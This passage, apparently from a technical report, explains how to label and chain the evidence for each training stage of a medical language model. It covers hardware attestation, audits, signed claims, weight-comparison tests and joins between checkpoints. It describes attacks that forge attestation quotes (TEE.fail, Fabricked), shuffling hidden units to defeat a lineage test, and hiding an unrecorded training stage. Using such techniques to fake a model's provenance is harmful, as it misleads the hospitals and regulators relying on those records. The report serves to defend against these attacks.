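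Memory is a tighter limit. A pretraining run of 10^24 FLOP would suit a model of about 8 billion parameters. Updating all its weights with a common form of AdamW takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes, but the GPU in the experiments had only 94. Chantasantitam and colleagues avoided the problem by training small adapters. The W3 developer could do the same and merge the adapter into the weights afterwards, provided the attested program also did the merging. To update all the weights instead, the developer would need several GPUs.

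The method could in principle extend to a cluster. RFC 9334 allows for a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the others and reports on the whole. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could attest its share of the dataset and that a verifier could combine the dataset hashes. They leave the rest to future work, including what happens if one machine is corrupted.

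Combining the hashes is probably easier than verifying the exchanges between machines. In distributed training the machines exchange updates at every step, so a verifier would also have to know that each machine received the correct updates from attested partners. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced protection across an entire rack of its Vera Rubin processors. That protects the environment, but it doesn't by itself produce a statement tying W2 and a dataset to W3. For a stage on many machines, the label should record which machines supplied evidence and whether that evidence covers the traffic between them.

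### Who and what the hospital has to trust

The first requirement is that the chip maker keeps its keys safe. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises the process for installing keys can forge evidence. Some manufacturers generate a key outside the device and copy it in, so its secrecy depends on how well the factory protects it. One failure there could affect every stage attested on that maker's chips.

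The TDX software and the GPU's firmware enforce the isolation that the measurements depend on, and both can have flaws. The quote identifies their versions, so a verifier can reject a faulty version, but only after someone has found the fault.

The hospital also relies on the measured program. A hash identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. An attestation can show that a program for private training ran, but not that it delivers the promised privacy. The measurement is also taken at the start, and Asokan warns that the guarantees become uncertain if someone exploits a bug while the program is running. A virtual machine with a full operating system contains a lot of code in which an attacker could find such a bug.

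How much an attestation can be trusted also depends on who has physical access to the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an adversary who controls all the software on the host, and they checked their protocol against that adversary with Tamarin, a formal verification tool. They exclude physical attacks, which is reasonable if the developer rents a virtual machine from a cloud company and has no physical access to the hardware. If the developer owns the server, the hospital is relying on attestation to constrain the one party that can tamper with the hardware.

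RFC 9334 notes that possession of a device makes several attacks possible, so a verifier may want to trust only particular machines in secure premises, rather than everything a manufacturer has made. For W3, an independent data-centre operator could confirm that a particular machine was in its custody during the run, but confirmation from the developer would add nothing. The draft by Voit and colleagues makes the chip vendor and the hardware and firmware identity mandatory but leaves the identity of the individual machine optional. A training label should require the machine's identity, because without it nobody can connect the quote to a custody record.

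### Forged attestations

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers and let them forge attestations that passed verification. The attack affects Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5 memory. It also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on the CPU's attestation. An attacker needs physical access, administrator control of the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix.

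Fabricked, disclosed in 2026, affects AMD's SEV-SNP. It requires control of the host's software but no physical access or special equipment, so it costs almost nothing for anyone who already runs the host. AMD responded with firmware updates.

DDRop followed in September 2026. A relying party should mark its attested stages "under review" until it has checked its labels against the affected hardware, the access required, the cost and the vendors' responses.

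TEE.fail and Fabricked call for different checks. AMD's firmware updates for Fabricked give verifiers a version number to test, so a hospital can tell which stages ran before the update and which ran after. The update doesn't repair the earlier stages. TEE.fail has no such version number to test. The chip makers regard it as out of scope, so a verifier that follows their reference values may go on affirming the affected machines. The hospital has to learn of the problem from another source, so the record should name a person who follows security disclosures.

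Custody also has two parts: physical access to the host machine and administrative control of it. A developer that rents a virtual machine normally has neither, while one that rents a whole server may have some control. The label should record who had each.

### Re-rating W3

Suppose the developer trained W3 in its own server room in March 2025, and the hospital received the quote when the run ended. The second column below shows the label as first issued, and the third shows it after a review prompted by TEE.fail. The details are invented, and a real label would include the hashes and exact version numbers.

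| Field | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The reviewed program, given W2, dataset D and configuration T, produced W3. | Unchanged |
| Backing | Attested | Claimed, with a quote that the developer could have forged |
| Hardware | One Intel Xeon server with TDX and DDR5 memory; one NVIDIA H100; identity of each chip | Unchanged; TEE.fail affects this server |
| Firmware | Versions of the TDX software, processor firmware, and GPU firmware and driver | Unchanged; no corrected version available |
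| Program | Hash of the virtual machine image; name of the independent reviewer who built it | Unchanged |
| Dates | Hospital issued the challenge on 3 March and received the quote on 2 April | Disclosure on 28 October; review on 10 November |
| Custody | Developer owned, housed and administered the server | Unchanged; decisive for the new rating |
| Verifier's result | Affirming for processor and GPU | Hospital overrides it with a warning for both |

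The label changes from "attested" to "claimed", even though nobody has shown that this developer forged anything, because the backing should describe what the evidence rules out. In April the quote appeared to rule out a false statement by the developer. By November it was known that anyone with such a machine could produce a valid quote for any hashes they liked, so the hospital was again depending on the developer's honesty.

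The date is still some evidence that the quote is genuine, because the developer would have needed a working method at least six months before the public disclosure to forge it. The hospital can mention this in a note and may reasonably give it some weight. This argument would not hold if the quote had first appeared in January 2026, because someone with an extracted key can sign a quote today for a run supposedly completed last year.

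The rating depends on who has custody of the server and on its hardware. If the developer had rented a virtual machine from an independent cloud company, W3 could stay "attested", but the label would need a new assumption that nobody at the cloud company helped the developer tamper with the server. Fabricked would not change this label, because the server has an Intel processor.

The proof for the adapter stage remains valid throughout, because it never covered where W3 came from.

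The developer cannot repair the old label with a new attestation, because no chip can attest a run that has already finished. The developer would have to repeat the instruction tuning in somebody else's data centre. At an assumed $3 an hour, 29 days on one H100 would cost about $2,100. But the repeat would produce slightly different weights, so the developer would also have to retrain the adapter and prove that stage again. At the 16.8 seconds a step reported for verifiable fine-tuning, the step proofs for 2,000 steps would take a little over nine hours. The hospital would then have a new model, and repeating its clinical tests could easily cost more than all the computing.

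## Labelling an audited stage and a stage the developer only describes

An independent auditor examined the medical pretraining that turned W1 into W2. For the pretraining that produced W1, the hospital has only the developer's account. The words "audited" and "claimed" are too vague to rely on, because an audit can last three weeks or several years, and a claim can be an unsigned line in a model card or a signed statement that outsiders have partly checked.

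### What to ask about an audit

The hospital needs to know exactly which statements the auditor examined, because an auditor who checked the licences for the medical text may have no opinion on how much compute the stage used. The hospital also needs to know what the auditor had access to and who chose it. An auditor who picks which logs to read learns more than one who reads only what the developer sends. The audit's duration limits how much the auditor could have examined. Its date matters less for a finished training run than for a live service, provided the auditor recorded a commitment to W2 at the time. The hospital should also ask who paid the auditor and what other business the auditor and the developer do together.

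Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) combine most of these facts into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They designed the levels for auditing safety and security across a whole frontier AI company, so the levels need some adaptation for one stage of a mid-sized model.

| Level | Access and methods | Can detect | Cannot detect | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
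|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of a system, runs its own tests, reads some internal documents and interviews key staff. | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
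| AAL-2, moderate | Months. The auditor also gets partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, compute records and part of the training data, and repeats some of the company's tests. | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years. The auditor has full access to models and training data, monitors continuously and may examine anything. | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs, if the compute accounting is adequate | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
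| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and destructive tests of sample chips. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

The independence requirements also get stricter with each level. At level 1, the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds waiting periods for staff who move between the auditor and the developer, and at level 3 someone other than the developer must pay for the audit.

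Even at level 3, the label needs to state the compute threshold above which the audit rules out undisclosed runs. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion in which compute accounting "confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". The medical stage used 1 per cent as much compute as the original pretraining, so a 1 per cent error in accounting for the pretraining could hide a second run as big as the medical stage.

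### Audits that contain proofs and attestations

At level 3, the auditor receives logs and compute accounts with cryptographic provenance. Brundage and colleagues give "proof of training" as an example of such provenance. Hardware attestation appears at level 4, so "audited" is not always weaker than "attested". A level-4 audit would include attestations as well as inspections by people looking for the physical tampering that makes it possible to forge them.

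If an audit includes a proof or a hardware report, the record should list that item separately, with its own statement and label. The auditor's opinion can then address matters the proof doesn't cover, such as whether the developer made other runs.

The word "attestation" can mean a signed hardware report or a statement by staff, so a record has to make clear which it means. Brundage and colleagues list "attestations about training processes" among the evidence at level 1, next to the company's written representations. These attestations are statements by staff and belong in the record as claims, because no signed hardware report supports them.

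### The label for W2 at two levels

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level-2 audit $1 million or more. The medical stage used about 6,900 H100 hours, which cost roughly $21,000 at $3 an hour, so nobody is likely to commission a full level-2 audit for that stage alone. A narrower examination with the same kind of access is more realistic. Its label should read "AAL-2 access, this stage only" so that readers don't assume the auditor reviewed the whole company.

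The labels below show how the same stage might look at each level. The details are invented.

| Field | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The developer told the auditor that it trained W1 on medical corpus D, using 10^22 FLOP, to produce W2. The auditor found nothing to contradict this. | The logs, compute records and data that the auditor sampled match the developer's description of the run from W1 to W2. A random sample of 3,000 documents from D contained no patient records. |
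| Access | Queries to both models; a written description of the run; two interviews | Training logs for days the auditor chose; compute records for the cluster; the committed corpus; both checkpoints, on the developer's premises |
| Duration and date | Three weeks in February 2026 | February to June 2026 |
| Identity of the checkpoints | The developer's word that it was serving W1 and W2 | The auditor hashed both files and matched the commitments in the record |
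| Independence | The developer paid; no other business between them | The developer paid; the auditor disclosed what share of its income this was; no recent exchange of staff |
| Taken on trust | The corpus, the compute and the link from W1 to W2 | Nobody altered the logs before the audit; the sampled parts are typical; the developer was not actively deceiving the auditor |
| Lapses if | The developer changes its account of the stage | Anyone finds an altered log or an undisclosed run, or the next stage started from a different file |

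The level-1 entry is barely stronger than a claim. An auditor who can only send queries to a model cannot hash its weights, so the audit does not establish that the tested model is the W2 in the record. The audit might show that W2 answers medical questions better than W1, as expected after medical training, but the improvement could have other causes.

At level 2, the sample supports a conclusion with a known margin of error. Training a model of 8 billion parameters takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so 10^22 FLOP corresponds to roughly 200 billion tokens, or about 200 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If one document in a thousand were a patient record, a random sample of 3,000 would miss all of them with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. A clean sample is therefore compatible with as many as 200,000 patient records in D.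 For a hospital that wants no patient records in D, the label should give the sample size as well as the result.

### The claimant form

A record of the original pretraining has to name whoever is making the claim. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, recommends this in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). It proposes three forms of signed statement: that a model has a particular hash, that it came from process P with inputs I, or that it has some property, such as a test score. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

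"Attested" here means that A signed the statement. In the running example's terms, all three forms are claims.

Like any signature, A's shows who made the statement and that nobody has since changed it or the model file it covers, but not that the statement is true. If the statement turns out to be false, the signature lets readers know whose statements to distrust. CoSAI has the reader decide whether to trust A, check the signature, and then believe the contents. The reader's reason for believing the contents is therefore trust in A. CoSAI goes too far when it adds that a signed statement lets a reader identify whether a model was trained on a specific dataset, because the reader learns only what A said about the dataset.

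CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. A label for W1 should therefore give the date training ended and the date of the signature.

Accountability also works only if somebody can discover a false statement and A has something to lose. A laboratory that expects to sell models for years has more to lose than a start-up that may soon close.

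### A claim inside a cryptographic chain

A long chain of signatures can make a claim look better supported than it is. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights and the deployed service to each answer. Each record contains the previous record's hash.

The sample record for training data includes the root of a Merkle tree over the documents and a field reading "all_licensed": true. A regulator verifies the full chain in nine steps, which involve checking signatures and comparing hashes but not examining licences. The licence entry has no field for an auditor's name, but it does have an audit date, so a reader could easily mistake it for an audited statement.

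The procedure tests very little, as the example's figures show. The example gives 15 million documents and 1.2 trillion tokens, an average of 80,000 tokens per document, which is about the length of a novel. The numbers are placeholders, but a verifier who followed all nine steps would accept them.

A developer could use the hashes to prove that a particular document belonged to the committed corpus, which might settle a dispute with a publisher. But the hospital cares whether a document was absent, and the draft offers no way to prove that. The chain also doesn't show that the weights came from the committed data, because only another signed statement links the two.

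Sharif's document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that the IETF has not endorsed. It expired on 2 October 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared. A developer who cites it as a standard overstates its status. A record that uses the format should give the licence entry as "developer A states that all documents are licensed" and mark its backing as "claimed".

### When developers' accounts were wrong

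In June 2026 IplanRIO, the city of Rio de Janeiro's information technology company, released the model Rio-3.5-Open-397B. 财联社 (Cailian Press), in *全球AI“黑马神话”一夜反转 被指套壳阿里千问* (2026), reported that the model's reputation collapsed in less than 24 hours. According to VietTimes' *"Ngựa ô AI" toàn cầu gục ngã chỉ sau một đêm*, a researcher from the Hugging Face community and the developers of another model, Nex-N2-Pro, concluded that Rio was a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. IplanRIO apologised and said it had uploaded a merged model meant for comparison tests instead of its own final version. It said it would publish the final version after finishing distillation (training on another model's answers) and further training.

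That explanation may be true, though it suggests that the advertised model wasn't finished. If so, a commitment signed at the end of training would have revealed the mistake, because the uploaded file would not have matched it. But if IplanRIO had meant to pass off the merge as its own work, it could have signed the merge, and the uploaded file would have matched.

Omissions are harder to classify. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* recounts that the software company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, in March 2026 without naming its base model. VentureBeat reported that a user intercepted the software's traffic within hours and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said the use was authorised.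 The conclusion of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the starting point as "a strong general-purpose model", which is accurate but of no use in a lineage record because it doesn't identify the model.

Dataconomy quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model was spent on its base, Kimi. If that claim is correct, a record that began with Cursor's own training would leave out about a quarter of the compute and all the data used to train Kimi.

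Asking a model where it came from doesn't establish its lineage. The Indian company 169Pi didn't mention Qwen when it announced its Alpie Seed model in November 2026, although the model card named Qwen3.5-9B as the base. *印度自研模型社死！照搬千问，仅塞提示词硬充印度造* (2026), a mocking article by 新智元, points out that the model's chat template contains an instruction to answer that 169Pi in India created it.

Accusers also make mistakes. In January 2026, KBS World's *Naver Defends Move to Use Chinese Open Source in Multimodal AI Model* reported that someone who had accused the South Korean start-up Upstage of using a Chinese model had withdrawn the accusation and apologised. A relying party therefore needs a test with a known error rate.

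### Testing whether two models share weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models were trained from separate random starting weights. The method relies on the fact that swapping two hidden units within a layer, along with their connections, leaves a model's answers unchanged. Before training, every ordering of the units is equally likely, and ordinary training favours none of them. So if two models are independent, shuffling the units of one should not make it resemble the other any less. If one inherited weights from the other, the original order will match far better than a shuffled one.

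The tester makes T shuffled copies and computes, apart from a rule for breaking ties,

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1).

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues reach far smaller values by pairing each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and testing whether the pairs fall in the original order.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture. All 69 related pairs gave extremely small p-values, including pairs with a model that had received 750 billion tokens of further training, or 37.5 per cent of its base's original training. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that extensive continued training can weaken comparisons of weights, but the medical stage added only about 1 per cent to W1's training, so the test should easily detect the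 connection between W1 and W2.

A developer can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues have a more robust version that compares the units' responses to text. It no longer guarantees exact p-values, but its results for 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The results were close to zero for every related pair.

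In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) use a score that shuffling cannot change. They multiply the matrices that lead into and out of each block of the network, remove the pattern that all trained networks of this type share, and compare what is left. On two benchmarks of small models, with 97 pairs in all, the score separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. But its p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of independent models in the comparison set. Their LLaMA-2 case study had seven unrelated models, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.125, which is too high to support an accusation.

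*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that anyone can run and reports no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs and the correct parent for 13 out of 13 derived models. The paper interprets this as "no errors at this scale". These results are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.8 per cent and with missing as many as one parent in five. Both bounds assume independent pairs, but these pairs share models, so the real uncertainty is larger. The tool gives no verdict when its estimated probability of descent is between 0.5 and 0.9.

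Bin Adil and Aamir can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge, which would be relevant to a case like Rio's. A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir find the mixture of parents that best fits the merged model. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply the candidate parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions.

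If the developer offers W1 only as an online service, the hospital can't compare weights. It could instead try the test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), which sends both models random prompts and checks whether they choose the same next token more often than unrelated control models do. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of positive verdicts were correct, and the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivations. Models trained on similar data can trigger false positives. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, half the size assumed for W1.

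### What a match or a non-match supports

A match between W1 and W2 shows that they share ancestry, but not which one descended from the other. The same result would appear if both had descended from a third model that the developer never mentioned. None of these tests measures compute or identifies the training data. Weight comparisons also miss distillation, because a new model trained on another model's answers inherits no weights from it.

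The claim that W1 started from random weights can only be tested against known models. Bin Adil and Aamir's reference database has 37 base models. If the hospital ran a separate test against each and treated any p-value below 0.01 as a match, an entirely original W1 would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one false match. The threshold therefore has to be much stricter. With Zhu and colleagues' method, a stricter threshold would miss few real relatives, because their p-values are far below any reasonable threshold.

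### The label for the pretraining claim

The invented label below keeps the claim separate from the evidence that supports part of it.

| Field | Entry for the stage from random weights to W1 |
|---|---|
| Statement | Developer A states that it trained W1 from random weights on corpus C, using 10^24 FLOP, and that C contained no patient records. |
| Backing | Claimed |
| Signature | A's key, with the date of signing and the date training ended |
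| Corroboration | In May 2026 a university laboratory with no ties to A compared W1's weights with 37 named base models. No p-value was below 0.0001. |
| Test details | Name and version of the test; hashes of all the checkpoints; published error rates; chance of a false match across all 37 comparisons, at most 0.4 per cent |
| What the test supports | W1 does not appear to inherit weights from any of the 37 models |
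| Still unsupported | The compute; the contents of C; the absence of an unpublished parent model or of distillation |
| Contradicting evidence | None found, with the date of the last search |

The backing stays "claimed" because the test gives no evidence about most of the statement. If the same laboratory had also compared W1 with W2, the record could include a separate statement, "W1 and W2 share weights", labelled "audited" with that narrow scope. A test that the hospital ran itself would belong under corroboration, with the hospital named as the tester.

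If the test finds a match, the entry should say, as Bin Adil and Aamir do, that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" the other model. It should also show the scores of unrelated pairs. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir note that people argued over that number for days until somebody compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen, and a record should include such a denial next to the score.

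## Writing the record and joining the stages

A record needs the same fields for every stage, and separate evidence that each stage started from the weights the previous stage ended with. The four labels provide neither, because each describes a single training run in terms that suit its own kind of evidence.

### The fields of a stage entry

A stage entry has to identify the input and output checkpoints, give the statement and its backing, and name whoever vouches for it. It also needs the assumptions, the exclusions, the relevant dates, an expiry date and a pointer to the evidence. Most of these can be copied from the labels, but a few need care.

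The writer should copy checkpoint identifiers exactly as they appear in the evidence. Writing "W2" in two entries makes them look connected, even if one piece of evidence contains a hash and the other only a version name.

The exclusions should include the scope of each observation. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a scheme for grading audits of AI agents. They want three facts about every important record: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the observer left out and why. They cite a company that hashed public web pages with a tool that stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses the tool returned exactly that many bytes, so each hash was probably correct for only the first part of the page. It is easy to make the same mistake with a checkpoint stored as several files by hashing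 only the first.

An expiry date for a finished training run tells readers when somebody must check the evidence again, because the evidence can lose its value even though the run can't change. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives a worked example about a bank's risk model, in which a type of proof that future quantum computers might break is acceptable because the regulator needs it for only five to ten years.

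The pointer should include a hash of the evidence so that nobody can replace the evidence later. For an attested stage, the pointer should lead to both the raw quote and the verifier's result. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) makes the same distinction between signed evidence and a verifier's appraisal for records of a model's answers.

The table below fills in the fields for the running example, with invented details. It assumes the developer rented the instruction-tuning server from an independent cloud company. If the developer had owned it, the backing would have dropped to "claimed" after TEE.fail.

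| Field | Pretraining | Medical pretraining | Instruction tuning | Adapter fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input checkpoint | None (random weights) | "Base-8B" | SHA-256 hash of a file | Commitment to field elements |
| Output checkpoint | "Base-8B" | "MedBase 2.1" | SHA-256 hash of a file | Commitment to field elements, covering base and adapter |
| Statement | Developer A trained the model on corpus C with 10^24 FLOP; C contained no patient records | The sampled logs, compute records and data match the description of a 10^22 FLOP run on corpus D | The reviewed program, given the input file, dataset and configuration, produced the output file | 2,000 steps of program Π on the committed dataset turn the input into the output; no example tagged as a patient record entered a batch |
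| Backing | Claimed | Audited (AAL-2 access, this stage only) | Attested | Proved |
| Who vouches | Developer A | The auditor | Intel and NVIDIA for the hardware; a reviewer for the program; the cloud company for custody | A reviewer for the constraints; the hospital ran the verifier itself |
| Assumptions | A is honest and kept accurate records | Nobody altered the logs; the samples are typical | Nobody with physical access helped to forge the quote | The hash function, proof system and setup are sound |
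| Exclusions | Nobody outside A checked the compute or the corpus | Documents and days outside the samples; undisclosed runs | What the dataset contains; other runs | Accuracy of the tags; other runs; origin of the input |
| Dates | Run ended August 2024; signed September 2024 | Run ended January 2025; audit February to June 2026 | Run March 2025; quote 2 April 2025 | Run and proof July 2026 |
| Check again | September 2027, or on any match with a known model | June 2027, or if anyone finds an altered log | Every six months, or on any disclosure about the hardware | July 2031, or on any disclosed flaw in the proof system |
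| Pointer | Signed statement; the laboratory's weight comparison | Audit report | Quote, GPU report and verifier's result | Proof, verification key and commitments |

### What a join has to establish

Suppose the evidence for one stage identifies its output as X, and the evidence for the next stage identifies its input as Y. The join is the statement that X and Y refer to the same weights. If X and Y are the same hash, a reader can confirm the join by comparing them. If X is a version name and Y is a hash, the reader can't compare them, so somebody has to supply evidence that they match.

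Each join therefore needs its own entry and its own backing. The record above has three joins inside the lineage, and the reader cannot compare two hashes at any of them. At W1 both entries use a product name. At W2 the auditor's report has a version name and the quote has a hash. At W3 the quote has a hash and the proof has a commitment to numbers in a different format. The hospital also needs to know that the company is serving W4, which requires a fourth join.

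### How W2 can change without a failed check

Suppose the auditor had the level-2 access described earlier but did not hash the files, and the audit report calls the output "MedBase 2.1". The developer finished that model in January 2025. In February it noticed that the model misread tables of laboratory results, so it trained the model for a few hundred more steps on tables exported from a clinic and kept the version name. In March it started instruction tuning from the patched file. When the audit began a year later, the developer gave the auditor the logs, corpus and checkpoint from January.

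The hospital now runs every check it can. The auditor's signature is valid, and the 3,000 documents sampled from the corpus contain no patient records. The attestation quote is genuine, and its input hash matches the hash in the record because the developer copied one from the other. The proof for the adapter stage verifies. Every statement in the four entries can be true even though an unrecorded stage lies between the file the auditor examined and the file the instruction-tuning program loaded. The clinic's tables, which may well contain patient data, are not in the record.

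This developer was only careless, but a dishonest one could use the same gap deliberately.

Comparing file sizes would not expose the patch, because further training changes the values of the weights but not their number. Length is a weak check even for ordinary files. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements of web pages in which 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between visits kept the same number of bytes.

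### Closing the gap at W2

The simplest repair is a common hash. The auditor hashes the output file and puts the hash in the report, and the hospital compares it with the hash in the quote. In the story above the two would differ, and the developer would have to explain why. If the auditor kept a hash in the working papers, a signed addendum giving that hash is enough. Otherwise the auditor has to match the file to the logs again, because a hash taken now identifies only the file that the developer presents now.

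Some auditors test a model without handling its weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes attestable audits, which run the tests inside trusted hardware so that outsiders can verify which model was tested. This would tie the auditor's test results, but not the auditor's reading of the training logs, to a particular W2.

Two files with different hashes can hold the same model. For example, the developer may have saved W2 with 32-bit numbers and given the instruction-tuning program a 16-bit copy. The auditor can then run a named conversion script on the audited file and check that the result has the hash in the quote. This is easy to check because a plain conversion, unlike training, rounds each number separately and gives the same bits every time. The join entry would read "script S turns the audited file into the file named in the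 quote", with the backing "audited". Compression methods that use sample data to adjust the weights belong in the record as stages.

Differences in packaging also cause false alarms. Large models usually come as several files, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard attaches signed histories to digital files, lets a provider describe each file separately or use one manifest for the whole model. Two tools can therefore produce different hashes for identical weights. A more robust identifier hashes each named array of weights together with its shape and number format, sorts the results and combines them into a Merkle root. It should cover the tokenizer and configuration file, since changing either can alter the model's answers. The identifier should also state the hash algorithm. The samples in C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine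 Learning* label the same hash value once as SHA-256 and once as SHA-1.

### Joining a file hash to a proof

The join at W3 is harder because the proof uses rounded versions of the weights in the file. The adapter label specified fixed-point numbers with 14 fractional bits, so the prover multiplies each weight by 2^14, rounds it to a whole number and represents the result in the finite field. Weights of 0.00098 and 0.00100 both become 16. The commitment therefore fixes only the rounded weights, which more than one file could have produced.

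The missing statement is that running encoding program E on the file whose hash is in the quote gives the values in the commitment. Before training starts, the developer could set up the attested program to compute the commitment as well as the hash of W3, so that the quote contains both. If instruction tuning has already finished, a second attested program can read W3 and output both values, because computing a commitment, unlike training, can be repeated at any time. The prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues already produces this kind of attestation for two different fingerprints of one dataset. An auditor with access to the weights could also compute both values directly.

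A proof could also close the gap. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit as working in two steps. The provider first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later ask for the result of an arbitrary function. In principle, the developer could prove that it knows a file whose hash matches the one in the quote and whose rounded weights match the commitment. But SHA-256 takes roughly 25,000 constraints for every 64 bytes, so a 16-gigabyte checkpoint would need about six trillion, and most developers will prefer the audit or the attestation.

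The choice affects the proved stage because, if the join is attested, somebody who can forge a quote can attach a valid proof to the wrong W3. A newly disclosed hardware flaw would put this join under review along with the instruction-tuning stage.

### W1 and the deployed model

At W1 both entries name "Base-8B", but the shared name doesn't prove that they refer to the same file. Companies reuse product names for corrected releases, and the medical company may have started from an early copy. Developer A should sign a hash of the file, and the auditor should hash the file that the medical run started from and compare the two. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces a tool that signs a model at the end of training and enters the signature in a public log, which also helps establish the date. Sigstore describes trusted provenance for the training workflow itself as a future step.

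If A will not supply a hash, or nobody kept the starting file, a comparison of weights can support a weaker join. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) proposes that a trusted authority test a claimed parent and child, using their weights and a probe dataset. The authority may be unable to confirm that the developer fine-tuned on the probe data, although similar data worked about as well in the experiments. A positive result would support the claim "MedBase 2.1 descends from Base-8B", but would not rule out unrecorded stages between them.

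*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* points out that reliable lineage also has to show that the approved components are the ones in service. A hospital that runs W4 on its own machines can check this by recomputing the commitment, if the company gives it the random padding. If the company hosts the model, the hospital needs an attested server that reports which weights it loaded. In the bank example, the auditor likewise combines the proof with an attestation of the deployment before issuing a certificate.

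The completed record would have these join entries:

| Join | Earlier identifier | Later identifier | Statement | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Hash signed by A | Hash in the auditor's addendum | The hashes are equal | None needed beyond the comparison |
| W2 | Hash in the auditor's addendum | Hash in the quote | Script S turns the first file into the second | Audited |
| W3 | Hash in the quote | Commitment in the proof | Program E turns the file into the committed values | Attested |
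| W4 in service | Commitment in the proof | Hash that the server reports | The server loaded the committed weights | Attested |

### What existing formats can carry

The record's file format can build on several existing supply-chain standards for signed statements about files. Each standard suits a different part of the record.

An in-toto statement names a subject by its hash and attaches a predicate, a block of information of a declared type. The maintainers of in-toto vet a set of predicate types for common uses, and developers can propose others. *Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)* (2022) describes the type closest to a stage entry. It records an attribute of a target (the entry's statement), the conditions under which the attribute holds (the assumptions), the evidence for it (the pointer), and the producer's name and signature (the person vouching). The entry's backing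 and expiry date would need their own fields.

In-toto calls every such signed statement an attestation, even one that is only a developer's claim. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) cautions against treating a signed build record as proof of anything beyond the properties it was designed to establish.

**The SLSA verification summary.** SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading how securely software was built. A party that has examined the evidence can publish the outcome as a verification summary, which is an in-toto predicate. The summary records the verifier, the time, the file, the policy and a result of PASSED or FAILED. It can also list the evidence examined, with a hash of each item. Readers who trust the verifier don't need to see that evidence, so the developer can keep it confidential.

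The summary lists the file's levels separately from a count of its dependencies at each level, and SLSA does not merge the two into one grade. SLSA allows custom level names that don't begin with "SLSA_". If each checkpoint's level is the backing of the stage that produced it, W4's summary would list W4 as PROVED and count one ATTESTED, one AUDITED and one CLAIMED dependency. This is compact and accurate, but the count doesn't show that the single claimed dependency accounts for 98.9 per cent of the compute, and the summary has no place for the evidence behind each join.

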